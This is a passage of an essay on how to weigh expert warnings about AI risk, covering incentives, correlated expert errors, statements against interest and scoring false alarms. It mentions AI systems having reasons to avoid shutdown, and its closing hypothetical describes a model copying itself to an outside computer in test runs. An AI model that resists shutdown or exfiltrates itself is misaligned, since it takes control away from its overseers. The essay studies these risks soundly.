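Once readers have assessed an expert's argument, it "screens off" the expert, meaning that her authority is no further evidence for the conclusion. The same goes for her salary, which affects only what she believes or says. This principle is convenient for Yudkowsky, whose critics like to mention his pay, but readers can check his reasoning without knowing what he earns.

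He also sets limits on this advice. A listener who can't follow the argument still has to trust the speaker. Experts are more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire. In the comments on *Argument Screens Off Authority*, he gave global warming as a case where the advice fails, because there are so many observations that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to decide whom to trust.

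One commenter pointed out that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Another, writing 17 years later, thought audiences now trust experts too little. Popular cranks win debates in front of people who wrongly think they can follow the technical points, and a partial check can easily miss the one flaw that ruins an argument.

Listeners can check some of the case for AI risk themselves. They need no training to see why a system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. It is much harder to judge whether developers will build systems that pursue goals in that way, and specialists disagree about it. Most listeners have to trust somebody on that question, so the speaker's incentives matter there.

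Incentives also affect which arguments people write down. Checking arguments protects a reader against a speaker's motives, but it doesn't correct for this selection. Suppose there are 20 good arguments for alarm and 20 for calm. Donors pay people to write up 15 of the arguments for alarm, while people write up only five of the arguments for calm. A reader who judges every published argument perfectly will still find three good arguments for alarm for every one for calm. If AI companies paid for the research instead, the imbalance could favor calm.

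### An accusation that fits everyone

In a forum discussion of why AI experts see more danger than superforecasters do, one participant suggested that the experts' jobs and status depend on the risk being high. Another replied that such explanations are too easy to vary. AI developers gain by playing down the risk, so the same reasoning explains their optimism, and it would apply equally to experts on nuclear war or climate change. Alexander made a similar objection to Taylor's essay on timelines. An explanation that fits every speaker on every subject can't help a listener decide who is right.

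Pointing out that both sides have incentives is a good reply to an accusation with no evidence behind it. But opposing incentives can differ in strength. A cigarette company and a lung charity both benefit when people believe them, and nobody concludes that their interests cancel out. Comparing incentives requires finding out how much each speaker would lose by changing her mind, and whether people who know the same things but have different stakes give different answers.

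The cancer drug study did part of this by counting conclusions according to who paid. The closest equivalent in AI is the AI Impacts comparison of industry with academia, where the median answer was at least 5% in both groups. If employers strongly shaped these answers, the two groups would probably differ more clearly. Nobody seems to have made a comparison for safety nonprofits that separates the effect of working at one from the effect of who chooses to work there. Until someone does, a listener who lowers their trust in a nonprofit director's warning because of incentives should lower their trust in reassurance from an engineer with as much at stake by about the same amount.

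### How many witnesses are there really?

Agreement among experts is reassuring only if they wouldn't all make the same mistake. Suppose each expert's estimate misses the truth by an error of the same typical size, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r. If n experts average their estimates, the variance of the average's error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single expert. For m fully independent experts it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

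m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), credit this result to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which called the resulting upper limits "remarkably low". At the 2026 summit, 59 experts gave estimates. If their errors correlate at 0.3, they are equivalent to about three independent experts (59/18.4), or nearly nine if the correlation is 0.1. Inviting more people of the same kind hardly helps, since even a million experts whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones.

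Nobody knows how strongly experts' mistakes about AI risk are correlated, and 0.3 is only an assumption. Broomell and Budescu list studies in which experts' judgments correlated at 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures can't go straight into the formula, which needs the correlation between experts' mistakes, because experts also agree with one another when they are accurate.

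A second group of 59 whose errors were independent of the first group's would double the total weight, from about three experts to about six. So a listener learns more from a few capable outsiders than from another large group of insiders. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is one such outsider. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that he had always worried more about climate change than about AI. When a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety invited him onto its advisory panel, he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and decided to think the question through.

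Gowers will have to read what the insiders have written, but his opinion can still add evidence to theirs. Goldman compares such a reader with a guru's follower. If the follower is as likely to agree with the guru when he is wrong as when he is right, her agreement adds nothing, even if she agrees only 80% of the time. If she looks for flaws, and so agrees 80% of the time when he is right but 60% when he is wrong, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 80/60, or 1.33. That is modest evidence, but if ten such readers checked separately and all agreed, the combined ratio would be about 18.

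The formula also has limits. If working in AI safety raises all 59 estimates by ten percentage points, the correlation stays the same and the average is ten points too high, however many people take part. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined data from expert panels on questions whose answers later became known. A few errors were enormous, and agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

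### Statements against interest

American courts usually distrust out-of-court statements, but they make an exception for some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them to be true. The equivalent here would be a safety researcher saying they have become less worried about AI risk, or an AI company employee saying they have become more worried.

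Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. Someone known for working on AI safety has little to gain by announcing that the danger is much smaller. Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further and quit his AI safety job in December 2025, because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work.

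Such a clean example is harder to find at an AI company. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which is high for an employee of a company that was about to sell shares. But his post gave only one figure, so it doesn't show that his estimate rose. He also leads a safety team, which matters more to his employer if the danger is serious. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger called the current risks low, which is easier for an employer to accept. Amodei did move towards alarm between 2023 and 2026, but the change was in his view on whether to slow down, and by 2026 slowing down may have suited his company.

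At most, a statement against interest shows that the speaker is sincere. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people hear Hubinger's 10% as an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. The objection holds whether or not Hubinger is sincere, and it applies equally to Dalrymple's 5–8%.

Listeners should also ask how the statement reached them. If 3% of the roughly 1,100 people in the AI safety field sharply lower their estimates of the risk each year and 3% sharply raise them, that makes about 33 converts in each direction, and a journalist can easily find one of either kind. Former opponents may also welcome a convert warmly, which makes the change of mind less of a sacrifice than it looks. A count of everyone who changed their estimate, in both directions, would be much better evidence than the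 most striking example.

### How often may an honest person cry wolf?

In her blog post on crying wolf, Katja Grace points out that the boy in the fable was lying, whereas people now use the phrase for anyone who raises a false alarm. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack.

A reader replied that this is the shepherd's calculation. For the neighbours, who have to drop their work and run up the hill, the loss of his flock may be only ten times as bad as a wasted trip. The shepherd should still shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, but the neighbours should come only if it is above 10%. Likewise, a nonprofit needs only a press release to issue a warning, but a government that acts on it may delay a useful technology by a year. It can therefore be right to give an honest warning at 5% even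 though listeners should not act on it, so they need to be told the probability too.

Scoring people's warnings, as Grace proposes, takes many predictions when the events are unlikely. Suppose someone warns of 20 unrelated dangers, gives each a 5% chance, and none of them happens. The chance of that was 36% if her estimates were right and 82% if the true risk was 1% each time, so this result is only 2.3-to-1 evidence that she exaggerated. After 60 such warnings with no disaster, it would be about 12 to 1. Another reader noted that a warning can prevent the disaster and then look like a false alarm, so a fair scorer has to record what people did in response.

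Few people who warn about AI have made 60 dated predictions, so critics tend to search their old writings instead. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident that AI would become powerful suddenly. After readers pointed to a more favourable interpretation of another example in the post, its author said the example needed more caveats or should perhaps have been left out. A critic who chooses which old statements to count and how to interpret them can make a record look better or worse than it was, which is harder to do with dated predictions that have clear outcomes.

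Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposes a simpler check, in which people pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels basically the same as June 2025 did. Valentine suspects that they will instead say powerful AI is taking slightly longer than expected but is still imminent. Setting the date in advance makes it harder to keep pushing back the predicted danger. But Valentine admits to not knowing how to define "basically" the same, so both sides could claim in 2028 that the test supported them.

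### One warning, step by step

Farida, the hypothetical director of a nonprofit that tests AI models, tells a newspaper that one company's newest model copied itself to an outside computer in 4 of 200 test runs. She also puts the chance that AI permanently escapes human control by 2050 at 20%. Forty other researchers have published estimates of the same risk, which average 15%. Before reading the interview, a civil servant thought it 30% likely that the long-term danger was serious.

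He first considers that donors who worry about extinction pay most of the nonprofit's budget, so a low estimate could cost her a grant. He guesses that 90% of worried directors in her position would give such a warning, and so would 40% of unworried ones. But donors rarely back unworried directors, so he guesses that 90% of the directors they choose would be worried if the danger were serious, and 80% even if it were not. He would then hear the warning 85% of the time if the danger were serious and 80% of the time if it were not. The ratio of the two, 1.06, raises his estimate that the danger is serious from 30% to 31%. If he were certain that she was honest, his estimate would still rise only to about 33%. Her warning is weak evidence mainly because of how donors choose directors, and the possibility that she is lying makes very little difference.

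Next he asks how independent the forty researchers are. Twenty-five of them depend on the same main donor and read one another's work. If their errors correlate at 0.5, they count as about two independent experts. The other fifteen work at universities and companies in several countries, and if their errors correlate at 0.2, they count as about four. The average is 19% for the twenty-five and 8% for the fifteen, and he gives the 8% twice as much weight.

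The claim about copying is different, because he can check it. Farida has published the logs, a university team has repeated the test and seen the model copy itself in 3 of 200 runs, and the company, which would rather the claim weren't true, has confirmed it. Her donors are no longer a reason to doubt that the model copied itself. They could still have affected which results she publicised, so he asks what else she tested. She ran 30 kinds of test and the model passed 29, which the newspaper didn't mention.

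Finally he looks up her record. Over six years she has made 30 dated predictions about what AI models would do. She gave ten events a 10% chance, and one happened. She gave twenty a 50% chance, and eleven happened. He should take her predictions about next year's models seriously. Her record is a much weaker reason to trust her predictions about 2050, because in the forecasting tournament described earlier, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

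He advises his minister to have the company fix the copying fault before it releases the model. His memo cites the logs and the university's results but leaves out the 20%.
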